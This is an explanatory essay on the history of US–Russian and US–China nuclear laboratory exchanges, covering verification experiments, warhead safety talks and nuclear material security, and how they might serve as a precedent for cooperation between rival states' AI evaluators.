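# Nuclear laboratory exchanges between rival states as a precedent for limited cooperation between AI evaluators

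## What the laboratory exchanges were and who took part

Between 1988 and 2014, scientists from the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons worked directly with their counterparts in the Soviet Union and later Russia. They also ran a smaller exchange with China from 1994 to 1999. The work covered measuring test explosions, preventing warhead accidents, and protecting plutonium and enriched uranium from theft. Many of the participants also built the weapons that their governments pointed at each other.

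Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to cite these exchanges because they bear on whether technical bodies of rival states can work together on safety without giving away secrets. The same three American laboratories, under the same government department, took part in both the Russian and the Chinese exchanges, which overlapped for five years. The Russian exchange lasted about two decades. The Chinese exchange stopped in 1999, after a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China, in the Cox Report, of stealing warhead designs.

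A lab-to-lab exchange is technical work that scientists from two states' laboratories do directly with each other, with their governments' permission but without diplomats running it. Prindle, who was project manager for China at Sandia National Laboratories, described the Chinese case in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). Government officials on both sides supervised the program closely but stayed out of the technical meetings. Alla Kassianova of Stanford University describes a similar arrangement in the exchanges with Russia in *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Lab-to-Lab Cooperation*, published by PONARS Eurasia. The scientists proposed much of the work but could not begin without explicit authorisation from both governments.

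Much of the public record on the exchange with China comes from Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and pressed Washington to approve the exchange. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) argues that the exchange was right and that ending it was a mistake. His account agrees with Prindle's on most of the facts, but he is judging an exchange he helped found.

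### Weapons laboratories and the material they handle

A weapons laboratory is responsible for a nuclear warhead throughout its life. Its scientists design the warhead and help to build it, and the laboratory later takes it back from the armed forces for dismantling. When governments still tested warheads by exploding them, the laboratories also prepared and measured the tests. Hecker counts 1,054 American tests, 715 Soviet tests and only 45 or 46 Chinese tests. Since testing stopped in the 1990s, the laboratories have had to vouch for their warheads by combining old test data, computer simulation and new experiments, a practice Americans call stockpile stewardship.

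Much of the science is not secret. Los Alamos built a large particle accelerator for basic physics, and about 1,000 outside researchers used it every year. By the late 1980s they included scientists from several Chinese institutes. So before any exchange on weapons matters began, the laboratory already had limits on what visitors could see, and its staff had long practice in keeping to them. Several American and Russian participants later said they always knew where the limits were. Critics of the Chinese exchange did not share that view.

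The hard part of making a nuclear bomb is getting the material for it. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains a fast chain reaction, and bomb makers usually want about 90 per cent. Separating the two main kinds of uranium atom takes a large and expensive plant, because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions and their weights differ by little more than one per cent. Plutonium is almost as hard to get. It hardly exists in nature, so a country has to make it from uranium in a reactor and then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. Many more states can manage the explosives, electronics and precise machining. A thief who steals the finished material therefore skips the step that has held most bomb programs back. He would not need much, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, a lump roughly the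 size of an orange.

Nuclear material security, officially called "material protection, control and accounting", means making the material hard to steal and detecting any theft. Protection means fences, guards, and sensors that raise an alarm when someone enters. Control means deciding who may open the vault and recording each time they do. Accounting means weighing and measuring the material, recording the amounts, and checking the vault's contents against those records.

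For a joint demonstration near Beijing in 1998, according to Prindle, the American side brought the sensors, a computer that displayed entries and alarms, and software for the nuclear material accounts. The Chinese side supplied the vault, the nuclear material and the measuring instruments, including neutron coincidence counters. These counters can estimate how much plutonium a sealed container holds by counting neutrons that arrive together, because some plutonium atoms split spontaneously and release two or more neutrons at almost the same instant. Uranium atoms seldom split spontaneously, so the version for uranium contains a small neutron source that makes them split.

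Bookkeeping alone cannot catch every theft. If a plant handles a tonne of plutonium a year and measures it to within half a per cent, the uncertainty is five kilograms, close to the amount needed for a bomb. An insider who took a little at a time could keep the loss within that margin, so the plant also needs the guards and the locks. The uncertainty also makes good instruments worth sharing, even with a rival, and scientists can build and explain a counter like this without referring to warhead design. But using it to measure a real warhead component would help to show how much material the design uses.

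### The institutions

Three American weapons laboratories took part. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear explosive. Sandia, which has sites in both states, engineers the parts around it, including permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. All three belong to the Department of Energy, and since 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency within the department, has overseen them.

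Russia's two design institutes are in closed cities, which outsiders may enter only with a permit. Hecker pairs the institute at Sarov (VNIIEF) with Los Alamos and the one at Snezhinsk (VNIITF) with Livermore. A third institute, VNIIA in Moscow, also took part. The Ministry of Atomic Energy, or Minatom, oversaw the institutes. President Boris Yeltsin formed it from its Soviet predecessor in January 1992, and it kept civilian and military work together. Its successor is the state corporation Rosatom.

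The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) designs China's nuclear weapons. Its main site is at Mianyang in Sichuan province, and some of its older laboratories are hidden in the hills because the government feared Soviet bombing. A branch in Beijing, the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, does the theory and computer modelling for warheads. CAEP now employs about 23,000 people. Until 1998 it received its money and final approvals from COSTIND, a military commission that answered to the Central Military Commission. The government broke up COSTIND that year, and Hecker places CAEP under the armaments department of the People's Liberation Army.

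The China Institute of Atomic Energy (CIAE), just outside Beijing, is China's main civilian nuclear research institute. Soviet advisers helped set it up, and it contributed to the bomb program in the 1950s and 1960s. But when Hecker visited in 1994, its president, Sun Zuxun, told him with some pride that it did no defence work. Sun had been a visiting researcher at the Los Alamos accelerator in 1982–83. CIAE belonged to the China National Nuclear Corporation, the state company for civilian nuclear industry, and served as the country's main technical link to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material worldwide.

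The difference between CIAE and CAEP affected what each wanted from the Americans. Accounting for nuclear material is close to the centre of CIAE's work but marginal at CAEP. Hu Side, who became CAEP's head in 1994, told Hecker ten years later that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on material security and related subjects. His scientists wanted to cooperate on basic physics, but Washington mostly offered cooperation on material security.

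A third Chinese body, the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology in Xi'an, had conducted and analysed China's nuclear tests. The Americans wanted to work with it on verifying the test ban, but as of June 1998 COSTIND had not given permission.

### Chronology, 1988 to 2026

The dates for American work with Russia come mainly from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Timeline*, and those for China mainly from Hecker. Starting dates depend on which event is counted as the start. The table dates the US–China lab-to-lab program, which the American government called the China Arms Control Exchange, from July 1994, when Robert Einhorn of the State Department authorised it by letter. Zhang's *Continuing and Expanding US-China Cooperation on Nuclear Security* dates it from 1995, when the two steering groups first met, to 1998. Workshops followed in 1996 and joint projects in 1997.

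| Exchange | Start | Subject | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Verification Experiment, US and Soviet Union | August 1988 | Measuring the yield of one nuclear test in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan | September 1988, with the second test |
| Scientific work, US and Russian weapons laboratories | February 1992, with visits by the laboratories' directors | Very strong magnetic fields, hot plasmas, computing | No single date; a 2013 agreement that could have renewed it stayed frozen |
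| Scientific work, Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories | 1992–93 | High-pressure measurement and other science relevant to weapons | Still running, by Hecker's account |
| Nuclear material security, US and Russia | June 1994, with the first contracts | Protecting, controlling and counting plutonium and enriched uranium | December 2014, when Russia declined further help |
| US–China lab-to-lab program | July 1994 | Material security, test-ban verification, export control | 1999, after the Cox Report |
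| Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, US and Russia | Signed December 1994, in force June 1995 | Unclassified methods for keeping warheads safe and secure | June 2005, when the agreement expired |
| Material security, US laboratories and Chinese civilian institutes | May 2005, after a break of several years | Joint demonstration at CIAE, then training and site upgrades | Official engagement had broken down by 2026 |
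| Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security, Beijing | Agreed January 2011, opened March 2016 | Training in the protection of nuclear material | Open, under Chinese management |
| Workshops of Stanford University and Chinese institutes at Peking University | 2014 | Nuclear terrorism, tracing of nuclear material, North Korea | 2022 |
| US–China Track II Dialogue on Nuclear Security | 2018 | Expert talks without official negotiators | Continuing; latest meeting July 2026 |

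Three of these exchanges date from 1994. Charles Curtis, a senior official at the Department of Energy, authorised the first material-security contracts with the Russians in June of that year and backed the Chinese program in the same months. The United States paid for the Russian work, but by Prindle's account no money went to China, and each side made its own contribution. The two programs' budgets also differed greatly. The Russians were the Americans' scientific equals but had a collapsing economy, while the Chinese had a growing economy and far less experience of weapons.

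Civilian contacts began earlier than the table shows. In 1984, the year China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, American laboratories began training Chinese specialists in accounting for nuclear material. After the rupture of 1999, the civilian institutes resumed work, while CAEP took little part. Yanliang Pan wrote in *The Foreign Service Journal* in 2026 that a second chill began in 2018, when Washington heavily restricted civil nuclear exports to China. Simon Thorpe of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, writes that official channels on nuclear security are no longer working. His organisation still brings together experts from the two countries, who met in July 2026 at the Beijing training centre that their governments had jointly built.

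### AI evaluators and the appeal of the precedent

An AI evaluator is a government-backed or independent body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, such as helping an amateur to make a pathogen or break into a computer network. The most obvious American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department and successor to the US AI Safety Institute. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy among the other agencies with a stake in the work, and concludes that none of them is clearly in charge of it. An executive order of June 2026 began to set up classified testing of models' hacking abilities, but companies take part voluntarily. China has several ministries with an interest, a network called the China AI Safety and Development Association,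 and state-backed researchers such as those of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who tested 18 language models across seven areas of risk in July 2025. According to the Asia Society paper, however, it has no evaluator with clear authority. Los Alamos had an obvious counterpart at Sarov, but an American evaluator today would have trouble identifying one in China.

Commentators cite the nuclear record because it includes cases in which a state made itself safer by making its rival safer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) bases its argument on permissive action links, which it describes as an area of cooperation between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the joint tests of 1988. Camp and Bachman (2025) took up the subject for Sandia, a weapons laboratory, in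 *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

*China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) proposes shared incident reports and joint attempts to provoke models into misbehaving, modeled on the work that American and Soviet scientists did together on nuclear material security "during the Cold War". The first contracts for that work date from June 1994, two and a half years after the Soviet Union dissolved, and the United States was paying. The joint tests of 1988 are a better example of cooperation between two governments that still regarded each other as enemies. They required an agreement almost three inches thick.

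## How joint nuclear tests and warhead safety talks protected secrets

About a quarter of a century before those tests, Washington passed a warhead safety idea to Moscow without any agreement at all.

### Coded locks, 1961–63

By 1960 the United States kept large numbers of nuclear weapons in Europe, many of them assigned to allied aircraft and missiles. Members of Congress who visited worried that only a few American guards stood in the way of an unauthorised launch. Engineers at Sandia had a remedy called the permissive action link. A nuclear weapon goes off only if electrical signals pass through a series of switches and reach the detonators. The early links added another switch, which closed only when someone entered a numerical code. Commanders could keep the code far from the weapon or divide it between two people. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the links for American weapons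 in Europe.

An unauthorised Soviet launch would have done as much damage as a deliberate one, so Americans had a reason to want Soviet weapons locked too. Between 1961 and 1963 they spread word of the locking device without any meeting between the two countries' weapons laboratories. They used a public speech, a talk in Chicago and a Pugwash conference, one of a series where scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear weapons. John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, gave the speech at a symposium in Michigan in December 1962.

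*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* describes this as a transfer of "basic designs", which was possible because the early links were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapon. "Designs" may overstate what was shared. Many Soviet engineers could build a coded switch, but they could not easily know whether anyone had made one reliable enough for a weapon that had to work in war. The American announcement largely settled that question. It revealed nothing about the nuclear explosive, because the lock only interrupted the wiring, and it did not help anyone open an American lock without the code.

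Later permissive action links were harder to share because explaining how they worked meant explaining how the warhead fit together. Designers had buried them deep inside the warhead so that a thief who tried to bypass them would wreck the weapon. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) treats such differences between technologies as a reason rivals share some safety devices and withhold others. The same problem came up again when China asked for the links.

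The episode is a weak precedent for working together. Moscow promised nothing and gave nothing in return, so "cooperation", the term used in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, is a generous description. Soviet warheads did later carry coded locks, but Soviet leaders had their own reasons for keeping tight control of their weapons and might well have ordered the locks anyway.

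### Measuring each other's explosions, 1988

The joint tests grew out of a dispute over the size of Soviet explosions. President Nixon signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, and President Ford signed a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions in 1976. Together the treaties banned underground explosions of more than 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had ratified neither, but van der Vink and Paine (1993) point out in *The Politics of Verification* that both governments had observed them since 1977. The Reagan administration doubted that the Soviet Union was keeping to the limit.

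The treaties left the checking to seismology. Seismologists estimate the yield of a distant explosion from the magnitude *m* of the waves it sends through the earth, with a formula of this kind:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

Here *Y* is the yield in kilotons, the slope *b* is about 0.75, and the constant *a* depends on the rock. The hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of the wave's energy than the old, cold rock beneath the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet explosion produces a larger signal than an American one of the same size. Analysts who apply the Nevada constant to Kazakhstan will overestimate the yield of every test there. If the constant is too low by 0.3, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like an illegal one of 375.

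Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that the charges of Soviet cheating were wrong. *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal *Science*, reported that remote measurements could not give yields accurately enough for effective verification. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical matters, examined Soviet compliance in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*. The dispute was hard to settle from a distance because nobody outside the Soviet Union had an independent yield figure for any Soviet test to compare with the seismic estimate.

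From 1983 the Reagan administration pressed for measurements at the test site itself. It wanted to use a system called CORRTEX on every Soviet test above 50 kilotons. Technicians lower a cable into the ground close to the bomb and send a rapid series of electrical pulses down it, which reflect from the far end. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom upwards, so the pulses travel a shorter distance and return sooner. The return times show the shock front's position over time. *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* explains that the early speed of the front increases with the yield.

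Los Alamos scientists had a simple formula for turning these positions into a yield. If *R* is the distance of the front from the bomb at time *t*, and *W* is the yield, then

*R* = *k* *W*^(1/3) (*t* / *W*^(1/3))^*n*

where *k* and *n* are constants for the type of rock and *n* is a little under a half. Solving for *W* gives a yield proportional to *R* raised to the power 3/(1 − *n*), which is nearly 6. A one per cent error in the distance therefore becomes an error of nearly six per cent in the yield. The visitors need to know exactly where the bomb and the cable are, and they need to know the rock. That is why the method is more intrusive than seismology. The foreign team has to come to the shaft, survey it and put its own equipment next to a live nuclear weapon.

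Moscow preferred seismic measurement. In September 1987 the foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed in principle on an experiment but not on the method. In December they agreed to allow both methods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Each side would measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site, and if a method proved accurate, the governments would write it into the verification rules of the two treaties. Senior specialists from the weapons laboratories had joined the diplomats in Geneva in 1987 to work out the details. The ministers signed the full agreement in Moscow in May 1988. The American test was on 17 August and the Soviet one on 14 September, and at each, both countries measured the yield with their own hydrodynamic equipment.

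The cable also acted as an antenna for the electromagnetic pulse that a nuclear explosion creates when its gamma rays knock electrons loose. The first tiny fraction of a second of that pulse carries information about how fast the chain reaction grew, which a weapon designer would very much like to know about a rival's bomb. The Soviet team saw the danger while preparing for the tests. In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), a collection of participants' recollections, Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director at Snezhinsk, said his colleagues could hardly explain the problem without giving away part of what they wanted to protect.

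The explosion crushes the cable slowly compared with the speed of the nuclear reaction, so measuring the yield does not require the high-frequency part of the signal. The two sides agreed to filter that part out. The Americans kept the data they needed to measure the yield, and the Soviet side did not have to discuss what the filtered signal would have shown.

This is a form of negative guidance, in which a specialist steers his counterparts away from a classified point without explaining why it is classified. Its weakness is that asking people to avoid something reveals that there is something to avoid. The request probably revealed little in 1988, because the Americans present designed warheads themselves and knew what an electromagnetic pulse contains. It might have given less experienced people a useful hint. The method also depends on being able to separate the wanted signal from the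 secret one, which the physics made easy in this case.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* says the experiment made it possible to ratify the threshold treaty in 1990. Van der Vink and Paine credit the whole renegotiation from 1982 to 1990, which they say changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance and set precedents for tighter limits on testing. The measurements could also help seismologists, who need an explosion with a yield measured on the spot to correct the constant for Kazakhstan. But the Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, so American cables never measured a Soviet explosion under it.

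Several Soviet participants valued the contact with American scientists more than the cable measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, said at the time that the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists. Avrorin later said that the tests had taught both sides to work "at the edge of the classified task area." But Rodion Voznyuk, also of Snezhinsk, recalled that he and his colleagues had thought the experiment was a one-off whose importance would fade. The laboratories' directors did not exchange visits until 1992.

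### Opening discussion of the warheads themselves

In the joint tests, the visitors measured a shock wave in rock without having to discuss how the host had built the bomb or what might make it explode by accident. Talks under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange came closer to those subjects, because people cannot say much about a warhead's safety without discussing its explosives, its container and how workers take it apart.

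Russia had urgent reasons to talk. It was bringing Soviet warheads home from the other former republics and dismantling large numbers of them, and Chernobyl had made its designers dread accidents. Congress paid for the safe transport, storage and dismantling of former Soviet weapons through the Nunn-Lugar program. Much of the early work was on containers. Sandia was designing a fire- and impact-resistant container for pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. This raised delicate questions because the designers needed to know something about the size and heat output of Russian pits. Jerry Freedman, who worked on the container for Sandia, credited Rady Ilkaev of Sarov with identifying which facts the design really needed. A container generally only has to be large enough and cool enough, so an upper limit can often replace the exact figure.

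In December 1992 Russian visitors to Los Alamos asked to talk privately about dismantling warheads. Ilkaev warned that both sides would have to manage any cooperation carefully. Paul White of Los Alamos passed the proposal to Washington. While he waited for an answer, Roger Hagengruber, a vice president of Sandia, set aside $1 million from the laboratory's weapons budget for work with the Russians, and the State Department approved joint seminars on safety and security. In July 1993 six Americans and about 30 Russians met at a civilian metals institute in Ekaterinburg. They planned workshops on risk assessment and transport security, and thought a glossary would help. By the end of September they had 40 projects under way, worth $500,000 in all.

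Voznyuk thought the workshops were important because they allowed Russian security officers "to see that scientists could talk without violating any security regulations." White believed they reassured both governments in the same way. Formal negotiations began in February 1994 and took only three short rounds. Mikhailov, by then minister of atomic energy, signed the agreement with the American energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, on 16 December 1994.

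A joint steering committee oversaw the exchange, and three working groups, each with an American and a Russian chairman, did the technical work. Los Alamos and Sarov worked on the safety of dismantling warheads. Sandia and VNIIA, the Moscow institute, worked on protecting warheads by external means, such as containers and secure vehicles. Livermore and Snezhinsk covered emergency response and the handling of sensitive information. German Smirnov of VNIIA, co-chairman of the group on external protection, said it moved faster than the others because its subject was the least sensitive. The group on dismantling did not hold its first formal workshop until June 2000, seven and a half years after Ilkaev had raised the subject.

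Olga Vorontsova of Sarov explained the rules in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' roundtable. The two sides could not exchange some information under any conditions, while other information could be shared with anyone. Most of the exchange involved a third category, which American and Russian specialists could discuss with each other but not with outsiders. Information about a weakness in a storage site or a method of handling a damaged warhead could help a terrorist even if it revealed no design secrets. Both countries therefore had a common interest in keeping this information from everyone else, and Vorontsova counted the procedures for doing so among the program's achievements.

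Much depended on the participants' judgement. When the Americans invited Arkady Brish, a veteran designer at VNIIA, to lecture at Sandia, Mikhailov told him he could describe broad approaches but should avoid details. The best-known example of useful sharing came from the workshop of 2000. During dismantling, high explosive sometimes sticks to other parts of the warhead. Livermore's specialists described how they dissolved it with dimethyl sulfoxide, a common solvent, and the Russians replied that the United States "has given us a gift." The technique could make a dangerous job safer, and explaining it did not require either country to reveal how it shaped the explosive or what lay beneath it.

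Some decisions belonged to government departments rather than the scientists. After a meeting between Mikhailov and O'Leary, the Russian side believed that the United States would supply modern high-speed computers. The State and Commerce departments prohibited the transfer of these machines, which can simulate nuclear explosions. The Energy Department's head of defence programs tried and failed to get round the ban, and the Russians resented it for years.

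Participants gave most of these accounts between 2012 and 2015, well after the exchange had ended. Many wanted it revived, so they had little reason to dwell on what went wrong. But the accounts come from both countries and include sharp complaints about money and bureaucracy, and nobody mentions a leaked secret.

### Watching a warhead without opening its container

The largest project of the exchange avoided exposing the secrets inside the warhead by keeping it in its container. Russian weapons institutes and companies built AMIS, an automated system that monitored the warhead's condition during storage and transport. Sandia developed a similar system called T-1. VNIIA, a Russian weapons institute, then tested T-1 and Sandia tested AMIS, so each laboratory could judge for itself whether the other's equipment worked.

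Systems like these rely on tamper-indicating devices, such as seals that show whether someone has opened a container but do not prevent it. A loop of optical fibre round the lid, for example, stops carrying light when cut. VNIIA tested fibre-optic sensors under the exchange. *SNL/VNIIEF Storage Monitoring Collaboration* describes how Sandia and Sarov developed a "Smart Bolt" tag for stores of nuclear material. One aim of the work was to reduce the need for intrusive visits, because a reliable seal lets an inspector confirm without going inside that nothing has changed since the last check.

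The Russian military took longer to persuade than the scientists. The 12th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defence (12th GUMO) looks after Russia's stored nuclear warheads. According to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, the directorate came to talks with the Americans sceptical of their motives. At first it would accept only equipment. It shipped American security systems to the warhead sites and installed them itself, so that the Americans would learn nothing about the sites or how their guards worked.

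Officers of the directorate became more willing to cooperate after they saw the test results from AMIS. They offered test sites at a defence ministry research centre in the north of Saint Petersburg, which was a safer place to admit foreigners than a working warhead depot. The resulting project, TOBOS, tested versions of the system for storage, road vehicles and trains. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA believed that TOBOS was the only project of the exchange in which the two countries' military agencies took an active part alongside the laboratories. The Russian defence ministry later began to introduce some of the technology at its own facilities, which suggests that it found the system useful.

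### Devices that answer only yes or no

A seal can show that nobody has opened a container, but not that there was a warhead in it to begin with. To confirm that, an inspector has to measure the contents, and the measurements would reveal too much. Gamma rays show the mixture of plutonium isotopes, and neutrons help show how much plutonium there is.

An information barrier lets an inspector have a measurement taken without seeing the data. The host places the closed container beside detectors connected to a computer in a sealed cabinet. The computer analyses the radiation and compares the result with limits that both sides agreed beforehand. It might check whether the container holds plutonium, whether there is less than one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239, as in weapons material, and whether the mass exceeds a certain figure. It then lights a green or red lamp, which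 is all the inspector sees, and erases the data.

A lamp that only signals yes or no can still reveal a secret if the inspector can choose the questions. Suppose he knows only that a component contains less than eight kilograms of plutonium. If he asks whether it contains more than four, then keeps asking about the midpoint of the remaining range, he will know the mass to within 250 grams after five answers. So the two sides have to agree on one generous limit in advance and make sure that nobody can change it afterwards.

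The two sides also find it difficult to agree on who should build the box. The host fears that an instrument made by the inspector will store or transmit data, while the inspector fears that one made by the host will show green whatever is in front of it. Designers try to satisfy both by developing the equipment jointly and keeping it simple enough for each side to examine. They can test it on unclassified material, and the inspector can pick one unit at random from several identical copies. American scientists demonstrated a system of this kind to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in August 2000, using a real plutonium weapon component.

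That year the two governments renewed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange and added warhead dismantling to its scope, in a sentence White called "deliberately ambiguous." VNIIA tested ways of confirming a warhead's identity. Snezhinsk wrote a scenario for taking warheads apart in front of foreign observers, with a model for training inspectors. White said the two governments never put this work to practical use. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that the two countries' monitoring arrangements covered many parts of their nuclear complexes but not warhead facilities.

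Treaties between Washington and Moscow have mostly limited missiles and bombers, which are much easier to count than warheads. Researchers are still working on how to verify warheads. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2024) described several techniques, including "warhead passports", which keep a running record for each warhead, and a cryptographic tool that can prove a statement about data without revealing the data. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a protocol for checking what a state declares about its warheads while keeping the details secret, and calls it feasible for real agreements. Cryptography can show that a state has not altered its records, but someone still has to check that the records match what is in the containers, which raises the measurement problem again.

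### Why the agreement lapsed

Work on dismantling warheads helped end the exchange. In the early years both sides knew roughly where the secrets lay, because the subject was safety and the specialists had spent their careers on it. "Transparency" meant letting Americans confirm that Russia was really taking warheads apart, so they would need to see details that a discussion of fire or lightning hazards could leave out. Voznyuk recalled that the Russian authorities refused to allow joint computer modelling of dismantling and rejected the attempt to move into transparency. In 2003 officials told the institutes to sign no new contracts.

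The American participants mostly blamed their own side for losing focus. Richard Smith of Sandia said that a large amount of new funding around 2000 went mainly to subjects outside the original program. More laboratories joined, including some that had nothing to do with weapons. Robert Huelskamp, also of Sandia, thought the link with the two defence ministries began to break at about the same time. After the attacks of September 2001, counterterrorism added over 36 projects, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*. Vorontsova, at Sarov, saw the same drift. Some contracts became smaller but more sensitive, and others moved into creating civilian jobs for weapons scientists, which worried Rosatom.

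Russia and the United States had also been arguing over who would pay if American personnel caused damage in Russia. Arms Control Today reported that, in a separate program to dispose of plutonium, the Kremlin read the older wording as protecting Americans even if they did the damage on purpose. Negotiators reached a preliminary settlement of that dispute in July 2005, but Moscow took more than a year to sign it. The warhead agreement had expired in June 2005, and in 2006 the United States proposed two additional documents for the exchange, on liability and intellectual property. The talks dragged on, and without a settled legal basis the institutes could not sign new contracts. In 2008 Sergei Kiriyenko, the head of Rosatom, suggested dropping the expanded language and starting again with a separate agreement on scientific research.

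Vorontsova concluded that the program had exhausted itself, at least judged by the aims of the 1990s. Her view is hard to reconcile with the complaints of colleagues who still had work they wanted to do, but both could be right if the uncontroversial safety topics had dwindled and the remaining ones were too sensitive for Moscow. Specialists kept meeting once a year to present papers, without contracts. Sandia had no new projects by 2006 and finished the last of the old ones by 2009.

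## How American and Russian laboratories secured nuclear material together

While some American and Russian specialists discussed how to keep warheads safe, others worked to prevent theft of the uranium and plutonium used in them. The effort to prevent theft was much larger. The United States spent more than $1 billion on it over two decades, and some of the work took place in cities that Soviet maps had left out.

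### The danger in 1991 and 1992

The Soviet Union had protected its nuclear material largely by watching the people who handled it and severely punishing those who broke the rules. That system weakened in the 1990s, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). The state paid nuclear workers late, criminal groups grew stronger, and the plants had little modern equipment to detect a theft or slow a thief. The US Department of Energy estimated that Russia had 603 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium in forms attractive to thieves, enough for almost 40,000 bombs. The material was not very radioactive, so a thief could handle it fairly safely.

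Talmadge's *Striking a Balance* (2005), which draws on interviews with participants, describes Building 116 of the Kurchatov Institute, about ten miles from the Kremlin. The building held a large amount of highly enriched uranium, and for several years after the Cold War only a broken-down wire fence and an unarmed night watchman protected it.

In 1992 an engineer at Luch, an institute in Podolsk south of Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months. He took amounts small enough to pass as normal losses in the plant's accounts, and the police caught him by chance. Russia had no reliable national record that might have shown such a loss. Even in 2001, after years of American help, only about a fifth of the sites with weapons-usable material were reporting their holdings to a national database.

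Washington also worried that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their knowledge abroad. In December 1991 Hecker used this concern to persuade James Watkins, the energy secretary, to let American weapons scientists work with Russian ones. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Nuclear cooperation essential*, Hecker recalls that the two governments approved visits between the laboratories' directors less than two months after the Soviet Union dissolved. In February 1992 Vladimir Belugin of Sarov and Vladimir Nechai of Snezhinsk visited Livermore and Los Alamos. Hecker and John Nuckolls, the director of Livermore, went to Sarov and Snezhinsk. The Russians had proposals for joint science ready when the Americans arrived, according to *Doomed to Cooperate*, Physics Today's review of the two-volume history of the same name that Hecker edited in 2016.

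Watkins restricted the laboratories to pure science because he expected the two governments to deal with security themselves. His department gave permission and helped with travel but provided no money. In October 1992 Los Alamos and Sarov signed their first contract, for experiments with pulsed power and very strong magnetic fields, and they carried out the experiments the next year. The two weapons laboratories learned that they could sign a contract with each other and keep to it, though the work did nothing to protect uranium.

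### Diplomats and laboratories on separate routes

The governments' own effort came under the Nunn-Lugar program, which Congress created in November 1991 with $400 million from the defence budget. Only about $10 million of that was for nuclear material security, and in early 1992 the Defense Department began negotiating with Minatom over how to use it.

The two sides managed only about one serious exchange every few months, because American officials could speak only from positions that several agencies had already agreed on. The Defense Department held the money, the Energy Department managed most of the work and the State Department had to approve travel. Russian officials did not want to admit to a foreign government that they had trouble guarding their own material. In September 1993 the two governments agreed on a model security upgrade at Elektrostal, a fuel factory. It covered a production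 line for low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment. The factory also had thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which Russian negotiators repeatedly refused to include.

The laboratories had been asking since early 1992 to work on the problem themselves. In January 1994 Los Alamos and Sarov signed an umbrella contract, which settled the general terms so that each new project needed only a short agreement. They also drew up a plan for nuclear material security but did not yet have permission to carry it out. In April Charles Curtis, the new undersecretary of energy, told Hecker to go ahead and promised to find the money. Los Alamos called Sarov, and the Russians got Moscow's approval after a weekend of telephone calls. Within six weeks Hecker was in Sarov signing six contracts. He signed others with Snezhinsk and the Kurchatov Institute.

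Hecker summed up the method as "you work your government, we'll work our government." Specialists from both countries agreed on a detailed plan for a particular building, then each group took it to its own ministry. Officials found it harder to reject a finished plan backed by their own experts than to argue over a general text. The Russian scientists also brought in the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, while the plans were still informal, which made the agency less likely to veto them later. Curtis and Mikhailov still had to agree to the plans.

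By Talmadge's count, the laboratories had begun work at nine Russian sites by the end of 1996. Five of them each held more than a tonne of highly enriched uranium and more than a tonne of plutonium. The government route reached 17 sites in the mid-1990s, but only Mayak, a large plutonium producer, held that much of both. Most of the others were research institutes and universities with much less material.

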